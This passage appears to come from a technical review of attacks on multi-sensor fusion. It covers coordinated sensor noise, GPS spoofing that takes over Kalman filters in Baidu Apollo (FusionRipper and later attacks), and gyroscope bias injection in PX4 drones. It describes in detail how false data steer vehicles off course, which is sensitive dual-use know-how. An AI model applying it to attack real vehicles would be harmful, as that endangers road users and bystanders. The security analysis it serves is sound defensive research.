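$$x_{CI} = P_{CI}\big[\omega P_A^{-1}x_A + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}x_B\big]$$

The filter sets the weight ω, between 0 and 1, to make P_CI small, for example by minimising the sum of the variances. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the two precisions, whereas ordinary fusion adds them.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* illustrates the effect with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion gives a combined variance of 0.5, which is correct if the errors are independent. If the estimates are copies of each other, the true variance is still 1, and covariance intersection gives 1.

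Covariance intersection loses accuracy when the errors are independent. Li calls the method pessimistic because it treats all sources as totally correlated. In the running example, it would give GPS a weight of ω = 0 and use only the LiDAR position, for a variance of 1 m² instead of 0.8 m². It is more useful when each estimate is more accurate in a different direction. Suppose one has a variance of 1 m² along the road and 4 m² across it, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives 1.6 m² in both directions, a smaller total than either estimate has alone, though twice what ordinary fusion would give.

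Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) prove in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* that covariance intersection gives the smallest reported covariance of any linear fusion rule that is conservative and introduces no bias. A conservative rule never reports a covariance smaller than the true one, whatever the correlation between the sources' errors. The result holds even when each source estimates only part of the state.

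The proof for covariance intersection assumes that both inputs are unbiased and that their covariances are accurate or too large. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) also gives the covariance condition, stating that the result is conservative if each input is. A shared false bias breaks these assumptions. Covariance intersection protects against double counting of ordinary zero-mean errors, but not against two sensors that report the same false position.

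In fact, no choice of weights does. Trumpf and colleagues require that the weights K₁ and K₂ on two full state estimates satisfy K₁ + K₂ = I, because otherwise fusion would distort correct inputs. If both inputs have the bias b, the fused estimate has the bias

$$K_1 b + K_2 b = b$$

for every pair of weights that meets this requirement. The filter could report a larger uncertainty if its designers inflated both input covariances enough to cover the bias. For a 10 m bias, that would mean adding 100 m² to each variance, which would make the sensors nearly useless in ordinary operation, and the estimate would still be wrong by 10 m.

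### Coordinated noise in an attitude filter

*Sensor CON-Fusion* (Nashimoto, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct experimental evidence about a Kalman filter. The filter in the study estimates inclination by combining the direction of gravity from an accelerometer, the rate of turn from a gyroscope and the heading from a magnetometer.

IEEE Spectrum's *New Security Technology Detects Malicious Cyberattacks on Drones, Cars, and Robots* describes a system that compares gyroscope data with combined accelerometer and magnetometer data. When the combined data are briefly noisy, the system ignores them and relies on the gyroscope. An adversary who corrupts only the accelerometer therefore creates a contradiction that the system can resolve.

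Nashimoto and colleagues used sound and magnetic fields to interfere with all three sensors. According to the survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), they controlled the estimated roll, pitch and yaw together. They found that fusion gave some resilience but did not prevent the attack. But outside simulation, the roll angle had an error and the false inclination "does not last long". The experiment therefore shows that coordinated noise can steer a real filter's estimate, but not that an attacker can do so accurately for a whole flight.

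Mitsubishi Electric, where Nashimoto worked, later developed software to detect this kind of interference. The software calculates gravity or the Earth's magnetic field in two ways from values already inside the fusion algorithm, then treats a difference between the results as an inconsistency (Mitsubishi Electric, 2019). The company gives a detection threshold of more than 42% inconsistency, but no false alarm rate.

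IEEE Spectrum reports two demonstrations on a small drone. In one, the researchers interfered with only the accelerometer while the check was running. The software detected a sustained mismatch between its readings and the gyroscope's, switched to the gyroscope and landed the drone safely. In the other, they interfered with both sensors without the check, and the drone fell. Because the researchers both added a sensor and removed the check, the comparison does not show whether the check would have caught interference with both sensors. It also cannot separate the effect of coordination from the effect of losing the gyroscope, which the system had relied on to land safely.

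### Hiding a car from three sensors

Other evidence comes from object detection in self-driving cars. These systems combine detections, not position estimates, but they also depend on sensors failing independently. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether small objects near a car could hide it from LiDAR, camera and radar at once. They designed each object to affect all three sensors, so they did not have to synchronise separate sources of interference.

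The researchers drove a test vehicle towards a target car from 30 m to 5 m in two scenes. Their fusion rule counted the car as detected if any one sensor found it, so the attack had to fool every sensor to hide the car. They also simulated the attack in 100 scenes from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and compared it with an earlier attack that affected only camera and LiDAR. The table gives the recall, the share of frames in which the system detected the car.

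| Test | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Any sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, no objects | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Road, two objects | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| KITTI, earlier attack on camera and LiDAR | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KITTI, objects affecting all three sensors | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The earlier attack almost blinded the camera but did not affect the fused result, because radar still detected every car. When an attack reached all three sensors, the same fusion rule failed in most frames. Redundancy protected the system reliably only when at least one sensor was unaffected.

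The road result is based on 351 frames with the objects and 343 without them. Fused recall stayed between 0.07 and 0.11 at speeds from 5 to 20 mph. It rose to 0.24 in the last 5 m of the approach, but detections at that distance may come too late. When the researchers fed the results into the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, it stopped 8 m short of the car without the attack but planned to hit the car in both scenes when the attack was present. They evaluated the planner's output and did not let the vehicle crash.

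Zhu and colleagues obtained these strong results in a setting that favoured the attack. They assumed full knowledge of the victim's perception system, chose the scenes and optimised the objects for them. On KITTI, random placement left the fused recall at 0.99, so the attack depends on careful preparation. Retraining the detectors to be less sensitive to the most vulnerable locations raised the recall under attack to 0.50, which is still far from a solution.

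They also measured how strongly each sensor affected several fusion systems. In one system that merged detections from separate models, LiDAR had 0.37 of the influence, the camera 0.35 and radar 0.28. In some systems that combined sensor data earlier, a single sensor had more than 0.8. An attack on that sensor alone may be enough to make such a system fail, just as the running example loses most of its protection when its LiDAR data is false.

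### An imaginary object on camera and LiDAR

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tried the opposite, making two sensors report an object that does not exist. They inserted a car or pedestrian into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data for 400 KITTI scenes. Their detection system reported the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%). The attack succeeded for 88% of cars and 83% of pedestrians.

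Khan and Hasan edited recorded data and did not physically interfere with the sensors, so their study tests what happens after an adversary has produced two convincing, aligned outputs. They acknowledge that real interference would have to reach both sensors in the same fusion cycle and stay aligned as the vehicle moved, despite sensor noise and changing light.

The experiment also lacks a control that would show whether agreement between the false signals mattered. Khan and Hasan report no success rate for false LiDAR points alone, for a false image alone, or for two false signals in different places. This is a serious gap because their system used PointPillars, which Zhu and colleagues used as a LiDAR-only detector, so the inserted points might have been enough without the image. The 85.5% figure shows that the system accepted coordinated false data, but not that it did so because the data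 was coordinated.

### How hard is it to make sensors agree?

There is a good case that coordinated noise is mainly a theoretical concern. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) note in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* that corrupting one sensor is often not enough and that fusion makes simple attacks harder. Zhu and colleagues call combining separate camera, LiDAR and radar attacks "almost mission impossible", because each works only for a limited time and all of them have to coincide. If three independent attacks each succeeded half the time, all three would succeed together only an eighth of the time.

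Even one sensor is difficult to control for long. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* reports that researchers often controlled an accelerometer's output for only one or two seconds, and at most 30, though others later controlled gyroscopes for up to about a minute. The effect Nashimoto and colleagues reported was also short-lived.

But the one-eighth figure assumes that the attacks are separate. In the road test, the objects affected three different sensors through one physical cause, so the synchronisation problem Zhu and colleagues described did not arise. A shared power supply is another common cause, although interference through it might not give the sensors the same false value.

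To hide a car, an adversary only has to make every sensor miss it, but shifting a fused position estimate without making the sensors disagree requires giving different sensors nearly the same false value and keeping those values consistent as the robot moves. None of the three studies did this with GPS and LiDAR localisation. The attitude experiment came closest, but its effect was inaccurate and brief.

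The lack of a demonstration is weak reassurance, since few researchers have looked for one. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), by Khan, Hasan and Tariqul Islam, reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars. Only a few of the studies examined multi-sensor fusion, and real-world testing was limited.

The difficulty of coordinating noise across sensors is a reasonable argument for using sensors that work on different physical principles, but a poor one for simply adding more sensors. A second GPS receiver helps reduce the effect of the receivers' independent errors, but the same counterfeit signals can reach both antennas. The number of corrupted sensors a filter can tolerate depends on how many can fail together as well as how many the robot carries.

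## When can one false sensor take over the fused position?

Readings from an uncorrupted sensor limit the damage from a false one only while the filter accepts them. In a take-over, the false sensor dominates the fused estimate, and the filter rejects the uncorrupted sensors' readings as outliers. The result is similar to that of coordinated noise across several sensors, but the adversary has to corrupt only one.

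### How the filter comes to reject the honest sensor

A take-over usually starts when the filter is unsure of its position. Suppose the robot in the running example has driven through a tunnel without usable readings, and the variance of its prediction, P⁻, has risen from 1 m² to 12 m². With Q = 0.2 m², this takes 55 predictions. The gain for the next GPS reading rises from 1/5 = 0.2 to 12/16 = 0.75, because an uncertain prediction gets little weight. The gate also widens, since S includes P⁻. For a threshold T on the normalised innovation squared, the largest shift that one accepted reading can cause is

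$$K\sqrt{T\,S} = \frac{P^-\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{P^- + R}}$$

With R = 4 m² and T = 3.841, this shift grows from 0.88 m to 5.88 m. The table shows both cases through the next LiDAR reading, assuming that the prediction was correct before the false reading arrived and that the LiDAR reading is exact.

| | P⁻ = 1 m² | P⁻ = 12 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Gain for GPS | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Largest GPS innovation accepted | 4.38 m | 7.84 m |
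| Largest shift in the estimate | 0.88 m | 5.88 m |
| Variance after the GPS update | 0.8 m² | 3 m² |
| Largest LiDAR innovation accepted | 2.63 m | 3.92 m |
| LiDAR innovation after the largest shift | 0.88 m | 5.88 m |
| Result for the LiDAR reading | Accepted | Rejected |

In the second case, the LiDAR reading is correct, but the estimate has moved almost 6 m away from it. Accepting the GPS reading has also reduced the variance from 12 m² to 3 m², which narrows the gate, so the filter discards the LiDAR reading as an outlier.

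A single false GPS reading can cause this rejection whenever

$$(P^-)^2 > (R_{\text{GPS}} + R_{\text{LiDAR}})\,P^- + R_{\text{GPS}}R_{\text{LiDAR}}$$

which in the running example means a P⁻ above about 5.7 m². The threshold T cancels out if both sensors use the same one. A stricter gate reduces the largest false shift, but it reduces the disagreement allowed for LiDAR by the same factor.

A rejected sensor's readings can normally pass the gate again later, because P grows while the filter has no updates, which widens the gate. But during a take-over, the filter is still accepting GPS readings, and each one reduces P, so the LiDAR gate stays narrow while the estimate moves further from the truth. If every GPS reading in the example is as false as the gate allows, the estimate can be about 17 m wrong after ten readings, while the filter reports a standard deviation of 0.9 m.

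When the filter's uncertainty is low, false GPS readings can cause only a limited error. If GPS and LiDAR both report at every step and the filter has settled, the predicted position variance P⁻ is about 0.5 m². The largest false GPS readings that pass the gate then shift the estimate by 0.47 m each, and LiDAR removes about a third of the accumulated error each time. The error levels off at about 1.5 m, however long the attack lasts.

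This limit holds only while LiDAR readings keep passing the gate. With an error of 1.5 m and ordinary sensor noise, the filter would reject about a quarter of the genuine LiDAR readings, and each rejection lets the estimate move further. A run of rejections could therefore start a take-over even if the filter's uncertainty was low at first.

### Worst cases in Baidu Apollo's filter

Shen and colleagues first described the take-over effect in 2020, in Baidu Apollo's Kalman filter. The filter combines GPS, LiDAR localisation and an IMU, and had the best reported accuracy (0.054 m) in their survey of localisation papers. Baidu released it only as a compiled program, so the researchers fed it sensor data and observed the output.

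The experiment used a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California, divided into windows of ten GPS readings, or ten seconds. For each reading in a window, an exhaustive search found the false position that moved the fused position furthest sideways. The search was repeated on a synthetic drive along a straight road at 45 mph, with no sensor noise.

In 76% of the windows from the real drive, even the worst false readings shifted the fused position by less than 0.895 m, the smallest deviation that would take a car off a local road. The first false reading moved the position by at most 0.06 m, and five LiDAR readings arrived before the next GPS reading. In the synthetic drive, the deviation never exceeded 0.076 m.

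But in 14% of the real windows, the deviation passed 2 m. It grew faster and faster, and the filter's chi-squared values showed that the filter was rejecting LiDAR in the later part of each window. The researchers found similar growth when they removed LiDAR from the synthetic drive. This supports their explanation that the filter in these windows was behaving as if GPS were its only source of position.

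Shen and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, based on curves fitted to ten points. This describes the ten seconds they measured fairly well, but it may not hold for longer. In the running example, once P has settled, each false GPS reading can add at most 0.88 m, so the growth becomes linear. If a linear filter also estimates velocity, the growth can be quadratic because the false readings corrupt the velocity too. Ten points are too few to distinguish these curves reliably.

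The worst cases may also be worse than reported. The search chose each false position to cause the largest immediate deviation, so it could miss a sequence that causes a smaller deviation at first but a larger one later.

An earlier result from the same group is harder to reconcile with the figure of 0.076 m. In *Poster* (2019), Shen, Won and colleagues also used Apollo's filter and a noise-free drive at constant speed on a straight road, but found a worst-case deviation of almost 2 m after ten GPS readings. The poster does not give the variance assigned to the simulated LiDAR position. A larger variance than in the 2020 study would weaken the LiDAR's corrections and might explain the difference, which the later paper does not discuss. This discrepancy is a reason for caution about the claim that noise-free fusion is nearly immune.

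### Four factors behind a take-over

To find out why only some windows were vulnerable, Shen and colleagues followed an error through the shortest sequence that includes a correction: a false GPS reading, an IMU prediction, an honest LiDAR reading and another false GPS reading. Let the injected errors be b₁ and b₂, and let D be the resulting deviation of the estimate. In one dimension, the steps are

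$$D_1 = K_1 b_1, \qquad D_{\text{IMU}} = F D_1$$

$$D_{\text{LiDAR}} = (1-K_L)\,D_{\text{IMU}}, \qquad D_2 = (1-K_2)\,D_{\text{LiDAR}} + K_2 b_2$$

where K₁ and K₂ are the gains for the two GPS readings and K_L is the gain for LiDAR.

The derivation contains four factors besides the injected errors. The first is the filter's initial uncertainty P. A large P raises K₁, so the first false reading has more effect. The second is the LiDAR's measurement variance. A large variance lowers K_L, so more of the error remains. The third is the gap between the LiDAR position and the position the filter would have estimated without an attack. The fourth is the IMU measurement, which enters through F and also affects the later gains.

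The third factor needs a correction because the published equation for the LiDAR step contains an extra term for this gap. That term cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, as in the equations above, because the attacked and unattacked filters would receive the same LiDAR reading. In a linear filter, the gap matters only if it makes the LiDAR reading fail the gate.

The effect of low confidence also depends on the gate. If the filter accepts the LiDAR reading, a large P increases both the LiDAR gain and the GPS gain. Suppose P⁻ is 12 m² and a false GPS reading shifts the estimate by 3 m. After another prediction, the LiDAR gain is 0.76, and one LiDAR reading reduces the error to about 0.7 m. Low confidence is far more dangerous when the shift is large enough for the filter to reject LiDAR.

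In the synthetic drive, a larger P, a larger LiDAR variance and greater acceleration each increased the deviation, although the effect of the LiDAR variance levelled off. A small LiDAR gap helped to correct the error, but a large one made the LiDAR reading an outlier and increased the deviation.

They then tested which factors were associated with take-over in the real drive. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures a linear relationship, and Fisher's exact test, which compares how often take-over occurred when a factor was high and when it was low. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

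| Factor | Pearson's r (p-value) | Odds ratio (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter uncertainty P | 0.42 (2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 21.09 (8.6 × 10⁻⁶) |
| LiDAR measurement variance | 0.44 (3.5 × 10⁻¹¹) | 11.78 (5.2 × 10⁻⁸) |
| LiDAR gap | 0.12 (0.084) | 5.91 (3.2 × 10⁻⁴) |
| IMU measurement | 0.01 (0.86) | 1.95 (0.11) |

Filter uncertainty and LiDAR variance had the strongest associations with take-over. The LiDAR gap had a weak linear correlation but a significant odds ratio, as one would expect if it matters only beyond a threshold. Shen and colleagues concluded that take-over occurs when sensor noise and LiDAR localisation errors make the filter relatively unconfident.

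The p-values overstate the strength of this evidence. They imply about 200 windows, but a 257-second recording contains only 25 separate ten-second windows, so most of the windows must overlap. A few difficult stretches of road could therefore account for many of the take-overs. Even the two strongest correlations are moderate, each accounting for less than a fifth of the variation in a linear model. The conclusion is plausible because the algebra and the synthetic tests also support it, but one short drive cannot show how common vulnerable periods are.

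### How often FusionRipper succeeded

An attacker outside the car cannot see P or the LiDAR variance. Shen and colleagues therefore designed FusionRipper, an attack that waits until the car responds unusually strongly to false GPS data and then increases the error. They tested it on the Apollo recording and on five recordings from South Korea, three from local roads and two from highways.

The success rate is the share of starting points from which the estimate reached a dangerous deviation. On local roads, the threshold was 0.895 m for leaving the road and 2.405 m for entering the opposite lane. If the attack could last two minutes, the success rate in every recording was at least 97% for the off-road goal and 91.3% for the wrong-way goal, though the paper's results table gives 91.1% as the lowest wrong-way rate. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average.

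These rates are for the best of 180 parameter combinations, chosen for each recording using the same data that produced the rates. Each of the six recordings had a different best combination. When the researchers chose the parameters on four of the Korean recordings and tested them on the fifth, average success fell to 84.2% for the off-road goal and 80.7% for the wrong-way goal. These rates are still high, and they are better estimates of how the attack would perform on a new road.

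The attack depended on timing. On the Apollo recording, the full attack succeeded from 98% of starting points for the off-road goal. It succeeded from 10.1% without the waiting stage and from 14.1% with only the waiting stage. Random false positions succeeded in 3.7% of cases. The gate and the LiDAR corrections were therefore effective against errors chosen without regard to the filter's state.

The Korean results fit poorly with the explanation based on LiDAR confidence. Those recordings lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR localisation needs, so the researchers substituted the true position at every step and gave it a fixed variance. They also chose the local recordings in which the filter was most confident. Changes in LiDAR variance therefore cannot have caused the take-overs there, yet the attack succeeded almost as often as on the Apollo recording. Something other than poor LiDAR localisation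 must have contributed. The GPS and IMU data still contained real noise, and a two-minute attack has more opportunities to succeed than a ten-second window.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the car's steering would interfere with the attack. When the position estimate moves to the right, the controller steers left towards what it calculates as the centre of the lane, so the real car leaves the lane on the left. With this response included, success on the Apollo recording was 97.0% for the off-road goal and 93.9% for the wrong-way goal, only slightly lower than before. In a simulator running the complete Apollo system, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other.

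### Does the vehicle's motion matter?

According to the correlation tests, the IMU measurement made no significant difference. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025). In a preliminary experiment with vehicles that were turning and changing speed, they observed take-over in 16.7% of cases. They then studied how acceleration and speed affect the filter's response to false GPS data.

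Their filter uses the error-state form, with 15 quantities: three each for the errors in position, velocity and orientation, and for the constant errors (biases) of the accelerometer and gyroscope. Acceleration enters the prediction matrix F in the block that converts orientation errors into velocity errors:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -f_U & f_N \\ f_U & 0 & -f_E \\ -f_N & f_E & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here f_E, f_N and f_U are the accelerometer readings in the east, north and up directions. On a level road at constant speed, f_E and f_N are zero, and f_U is about 9.8 m/s² because the accelerometer registers the road's support against gravity. A heading error then has no effect on the predicted velocity.

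If the car accelerates northwards at 2 m/s² while its heading estimate is wrong by 1°, the filter assigns part of the acceleration to the wrong direction. The sideways velocity error grows by about 0.035 m/s every second, and after five seconds the position is wrong by about 0.4 m. The filter doesn't have the actual heading error, only an estimate of its uncertainty, which the same block of F turns into sideways position uncertainty. This increases P⁻ and gives GPS a larger gain.

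Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated, noise-free data and found that the gain for GPS position rose with acceleration. At 2 m/s², a constant GPS error moved the estimate 16.43% further than expected. When speed and turn rate both increased, the excess reached 30.96%. At 2 m/s, changing only the turn rate altered the deviation by less than 2% on average. This is consistent with an effect of acceleration, because a turning car's sideways acceleration equals its speed times its turn rate. The fastest turn at 2 m/s produced about 0.4 m/s², compared with about 1.9 m/s² for the fastest turn at 6 m/s.

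Speed also affected the deviation when there was no acceleration. At 1 m/s on a straight road, the deviation was about a fifth smaller than expected. At 15 m/s it was 15.46% larger, and at higher speeds it levelled off at around 16% larger. When the researchers removed the velocity measurement from the filter, the deviation was 16.68% larger than expected at every acceleration they tested. So at high speed, the filter behaved almost as if it had no velocity measurement.

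The measurement equations suggest why speed matters. The injected errors affected only GPS position, so the velocity measurement stayed accurate and could conflict with a false sideways movement. But the filter can attribute the sideways velocity discrepancy to a heading error, which the equations multiply by the vehicle's speed. At 15 m/s, a heading error of 1° has the same effect as a sideways velocity of 0.26 m/s. At high speed, the filter can therefore reconcile the false position with the true velocity by making only a small heading correction. If this explanation is right, the effect of speed depends on whether and how a filter uses velocity measurements. It might also change if the false GPS signal altered the velocity reading.

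The researchers compared their simulation with Apollo's filter, using recordings of a vehicle driven at 0.5 to 4.5 m/s. The deviation increased with speed in both, and the simulation's average error was 1.33%. But all the deviations were between roughly 4.6 m and 5.2 m, so a ninefold increase in speed increased the deviation by little more than a tenth.

The study's main evidence is a comparison of its new attacks with FusionRipper on an Apollo recording. The new attacks started while the car was accelerating or cruising, and FusionRipper started at random points.

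| | FusionRipper | Motion-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road success | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Wrong-way success | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Mean time to leave the road (standard deviation) | 20.2 s (12.3 s) | 16.6 s (3.6 s) |
| Mean time to enter the opposite lane (standard deviation) | 24.5 s (13.2 s) | 21.8 s (2.9 s) |

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of motion, because the two methods also used different attack parameters. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept their motion-based timing and changed only the parameters. The success rate was 100% with their own parameters and zero with those that had worked best for FusionRipper. A fairer test would use the same parameters during acceleration, during cruising and at random times.

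Zhang and colleagues' FusionRipper results are also lower than those in the original study by Shen and colleagues, which obtained 84.3% for the off-road goal and 74.2% for the wrong-way goal. Those original figures are slightly higher than the motion-based attacks achieved. Both studies tested FusionRipper with three times the normal error in the false GPS data, apparently on the same recording. Zhang and colleagues included a delay for the attacker's reaction time in their error model, which may account for some of the difference.

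Motion probably changes the filter's response, since the effect follows from the equations and appears in both the simulation and Apollo's filter. How much it affects take-over is still uncertain. The original study isn't necessarily wrong. It also found that acceleration increased the deviation in synthetic data, and its real-world test could easily have missed the effect of brief accelerations because it used the average IMU reading over part of each window in a single four-minute drive.

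### How often each sensor reports

A sensor's influence depends on how often it reports as well as on its variance. In the running example, a 10 m GPS bias causes a lasting error of 2 m if GPS and LiDAR report equally often. If LiDAR reports five times for every GPS reading, as in Apollo, its five readings have a combined precision of 5, compared with 0.25 for the single GPS reading. The GPS share of the weight then falls from 20% to about 5%, and the lasting error falls to about 0.5 m. If GPS instead reports five times for every LiDAR reading, its share rises to 56% and the error to 5.6 m. These figures assume that the vehicle's movement adds little uncertainty between readings and that the filter accepts every reading.

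Whether one false sensor can take over also depends on how often other sensors correct the estimate. After a false GPS reading shifts the estimate by 0.88 m, five LiDAR readings would remove about 93% of the shift before the next GPS reading, while one would remove only half. With five, the next false reading would add to a much smaller error. Drones can have a related problem when a slow sensor corrects a fast one too late.

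Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) modelled this effect in *Analytic models of a loosely coupled GNSS/INS/LiDAR Kalman filter*. According to *The Ghost Navigator*, they found that update frequency significantly affects the success of false GPS data. They also found that the filter is more vulnerable during steady motion than during changing motion, which suggests that the IMU plays a limited role.

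Differences in update frequency make the other studies harder to compare. The Apollo tests by Shen and colleagues had five LiDAR readings for every GPS reading. Zhang and colleagues simulated GPS position and LiDAR at equal rates, which gives GPS more influence. A percentage increase in deviation measured at equal rates may not apply to a vehicle whose LiDAR updates much more often than its GPS.

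### Attacks that adapt to the filter

FusionRipper increases the injected error in a fixed pattern, so an attacker has to search for suitable parameters. *Security analysis and adaptive false data injection against multi-sensor fusion localization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead models how injected errors pass through an error-state Kalman filter, which *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* describes as common in vehicle localisation. It then uses constrained optimisation to calculate the errors that would produce a chosen deviation with the least injected energy, a measure of the injection's total size.

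As long as the filter accepts every reading, different sequences of errors can produce the same final deviation with different amounts of energy. Hu and colleagues report that their method needed significantly less energy than earlier attacks in simulations and real-world experiments, and that it adapted to different situations without repeated trials.

The finding weakens any defence that looks only for the pattern FusionRipper uses. It also means that other attacks might succeed more often than FusionRipper does. However, an attacker who relies on a model of the filter must know or accurately estimate its gains, which change with sensor confidence and motion. A lower-energy attack may also still be detected, since a detector may respond to the timing or direction of the errors as well as their size.

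*Anomaly detection and secure position estimation* (2025), by a different group, also describes false GPS data that passes the chi-squared test in a Kalman filter and causes the vehicle to leave the road.

### Control of the GPS output

The Apollo studies assumed that the attacker could already control what the GPS receiver reports, which is the hardest physical step. Shen et al. and Zhang et al. inserted false positions into the data rather than transmitting false satellite signals, which would have been illegal. The assumption is plausible because earlier researchers had misled GPS receivers in drones, ships and cars. But the attacks on fusion need unusually precise control, because the attacker must follow the vehicle's true position to within centimetres and keep the false position consistent with the vehicle's movement.

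The false readings must also look as reliable as real ones. Shen and colleagues gave them the median variance of the genuine GPS readings, with small random changes in one test. If interference made the receiver report a larger variance, the filter would give the receiver's readings less weight. In the running example, with P⁻ at 12 m², raising the reported GPS variance from 4 m² to 100 m² reduces the largest accepted shift from 5.88 m to 2.2 m.

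Zhang and colleagues came closest to a complete test. They inserted false GPS data into a small autonomous vehicle running Apollo, and it hit the kerb both on a straight road and in a turn. This shows that a false position estimate can send a real vehicle off course. The paper gives no success rate for these runs. The vehicle drove at only 1 to 4 m/s, so the claim about high-speed cruising rests on simulation and recorded data.

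### Results from other filters

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the filter in Baidu's Apollo, which used the same fusion module from version 2.0 to 10.0, according to Zhang and colleagues. Other companies keep their localisation software private, and Shen and colleagues say they could not tell whether systems such as Waymo's were vulnerable.

FusionRipper reached 100% success against two general-purpose Kalman filters for robots. This is weak evidence of take-over, because the filters' ordinary errors were 1.91 m and 1.17 m, already larger than the 0.895 m that counted as leaving the road. Even random false positions met the off-road goal in more than 95% of cases.

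Zhang and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence with Shenlan, an open-source system whose accuracy they describe as similar to Apollo's. Their attacks succeeded in every trial, but they had first searched for the most vulnerable starting point and the best parameters, then repeated the attack 100 times at that point. The result shows that Shenlan is vulnerable at some moments, but not how often those moments occur.

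A fusion system can also exclude a sensor that disagrees with the others. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) describes a system that combines GPS with LiDAR odometry, which estimates movement by comparing successive scans. When a chi-squared test indicates false GPS data, the system excludes GPS and relies on LiDAR until it can check the satellite signals using Chimera, a GPS authentication method. In tests with real LiDAR data and simulated GPS over three-minute periods, the system consistently detected spoofing attacks and limited their effect.

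This design avoids the takeover described above by deciding in advance which sensor to exclude. This makes sense when GPS is the likely target, but if the LiDAR data were false, the same rule could exclude an accurate GPS receiver.

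## What happens when sensors correct one another at different speeds?

In the cases so far, false readings did harm only by shifting the filter's estimate. In a drone, gyroscope readings also affect the motors more directly. A hovering drone has to counter a gust long before GPS can show that it has moved, so the autopilot responds to the gyroscope immediately, and the filter estimates the gyroscope's error later. If someone injects a false rotation, the filter may eventually estimate it correctly, but too late to keep the drone in place.

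### The fast path and the slow path

PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source drone autopilots, both use a chain of controllers. The outer ones turn a position error into a desired velocity, then a desired tilt, then a desired rate of turn. The last, the rate controller, compares that rate with the gyroscope's reading and sets the motors. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows only calibration, subtraction of the estimated bias, and smoothing between the gyroscope and the rate controller. According to *Copter Attitude Control*, ArduPilot runs its attitude control 400 times a second on common hardware.

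The filter treats gyroscope bias as part of the state x and corrects it slowly, mainly when GPS readings arrive, 5 to 10 times a second. *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion* (Han and Kim, 2026) adds that the filter passes its bias estimates to the rest of the autopilot only once a second. The filter also runs slightly behind real time, because PX4 stores incoming data so that it can match each delayed measurement with the IMU data from the same moment. It then projects the result forward to the present.

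PX4's filter uses IMU data only for prediction, never as a measurement, so there is no gyroscope innovation for a gate to compare with a threshold. Bad IMU data can instead produce large innovations for all the other sensors, according to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*. The filter may then reject accurate GPS readings, as happens during a take-over in a car.

The attitude filter that Nashimoto and colleagues attacked was better protected in this respect because it checked the gyroscope against the accelerometer and magnetometer. Han and Kim accept that such a filter can suppress a false gyroscope signal when the other sensors have little noise, but they object that the signal reaches the motors before the filter corrects it.

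### Why gyroscope bias is slow to appear

An accelerometer error a produces a velocity error of at, which GPS velocity readings contradict almost immediately. A gyroscope bias b has to pass through an extra stage. It first produces a tilt error of bt, and the tilt turns part of gravity into a sideways acceleration of about gbt, where g is 9.8 m/s². The resulting velocity and position errors are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,b\,t^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{6}\,g\,b\,t^3$$

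Suppose the two errors produce the same acceleration error after one second. After 0.1 s, the gyroscope's velocity error is only 5% of the accelerometer's, but it catches up at two seconds and is larger from then on. Without correction, the accelerometer error of 0.1 m/s² from the first section causes a position error of 5 m in ten seconds, while the matching gyroscope bias causes an error of about 17 m. The gyroscope error is therefore more harmful, and GPS also takes longer to reveal it.

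Han and Kim matched the two errors in this way and injected each into a hovering drone 50 times, using PX4 in a simulator.

| | Gyroscope bias | Accelerometer bias |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the filter's bias estimate responded | 2.46 s | 0.14 s |
| Largest deviation in position | 404.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Time of largest deviation | 49 s | 3 s |

The response times, sometimes called detection times, mark when the filter's bias estimate first changed enough for the filter to pass it on. No alarm went off. Similarly, the slides for Han and Kim's talk label 49 s and 3 s as correction times, but the paper gives them as the times of peak deviation. At peak deviation, a drone 400 m from where it should be has only stopped moving away and still has to fly back.

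The GPS update rate explains little of the difference between the gyroscope and accelerometer response times. The simulated receiver reported 20 times a second, faster than most real ones, so about 49 GPS readings arrived before the gyroscope estimate responded, compared with about three for the accelerometer. The extra stage between rotation and velocity probably matters more. Han and Kim write that the filter has to wait for the position to drift. This slightly overstates the problem, because PX4 also uses GPS velocity.

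During the delay, the rate controller's normal operation made matters worse. It turned the drone the opposite way until the biased reading was zero, which left the drone rotating while its gyroscope indicated that it was still. The average roll angle was 3.3° after one second and 38° after nine. Han and Kim describe the tilt as growing continuously, but the drone was almost level again at three seconds, which suggests that the outer controllers counteracted the tilt at first.

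### Why the filter's adaptation matters

The autopilot subtracts the estimated bias b̂ from each reading, so the drone responds to the difference b − b̂. If the injected bias is constant, the filter gradually learns it and the difference disappears. Suppose the difference shrinks exponentially with a time constant τ. The total false rotation is then

$$\int_0^\infty b\,e^{-t/\tau}\,dt = b\,\tau$$

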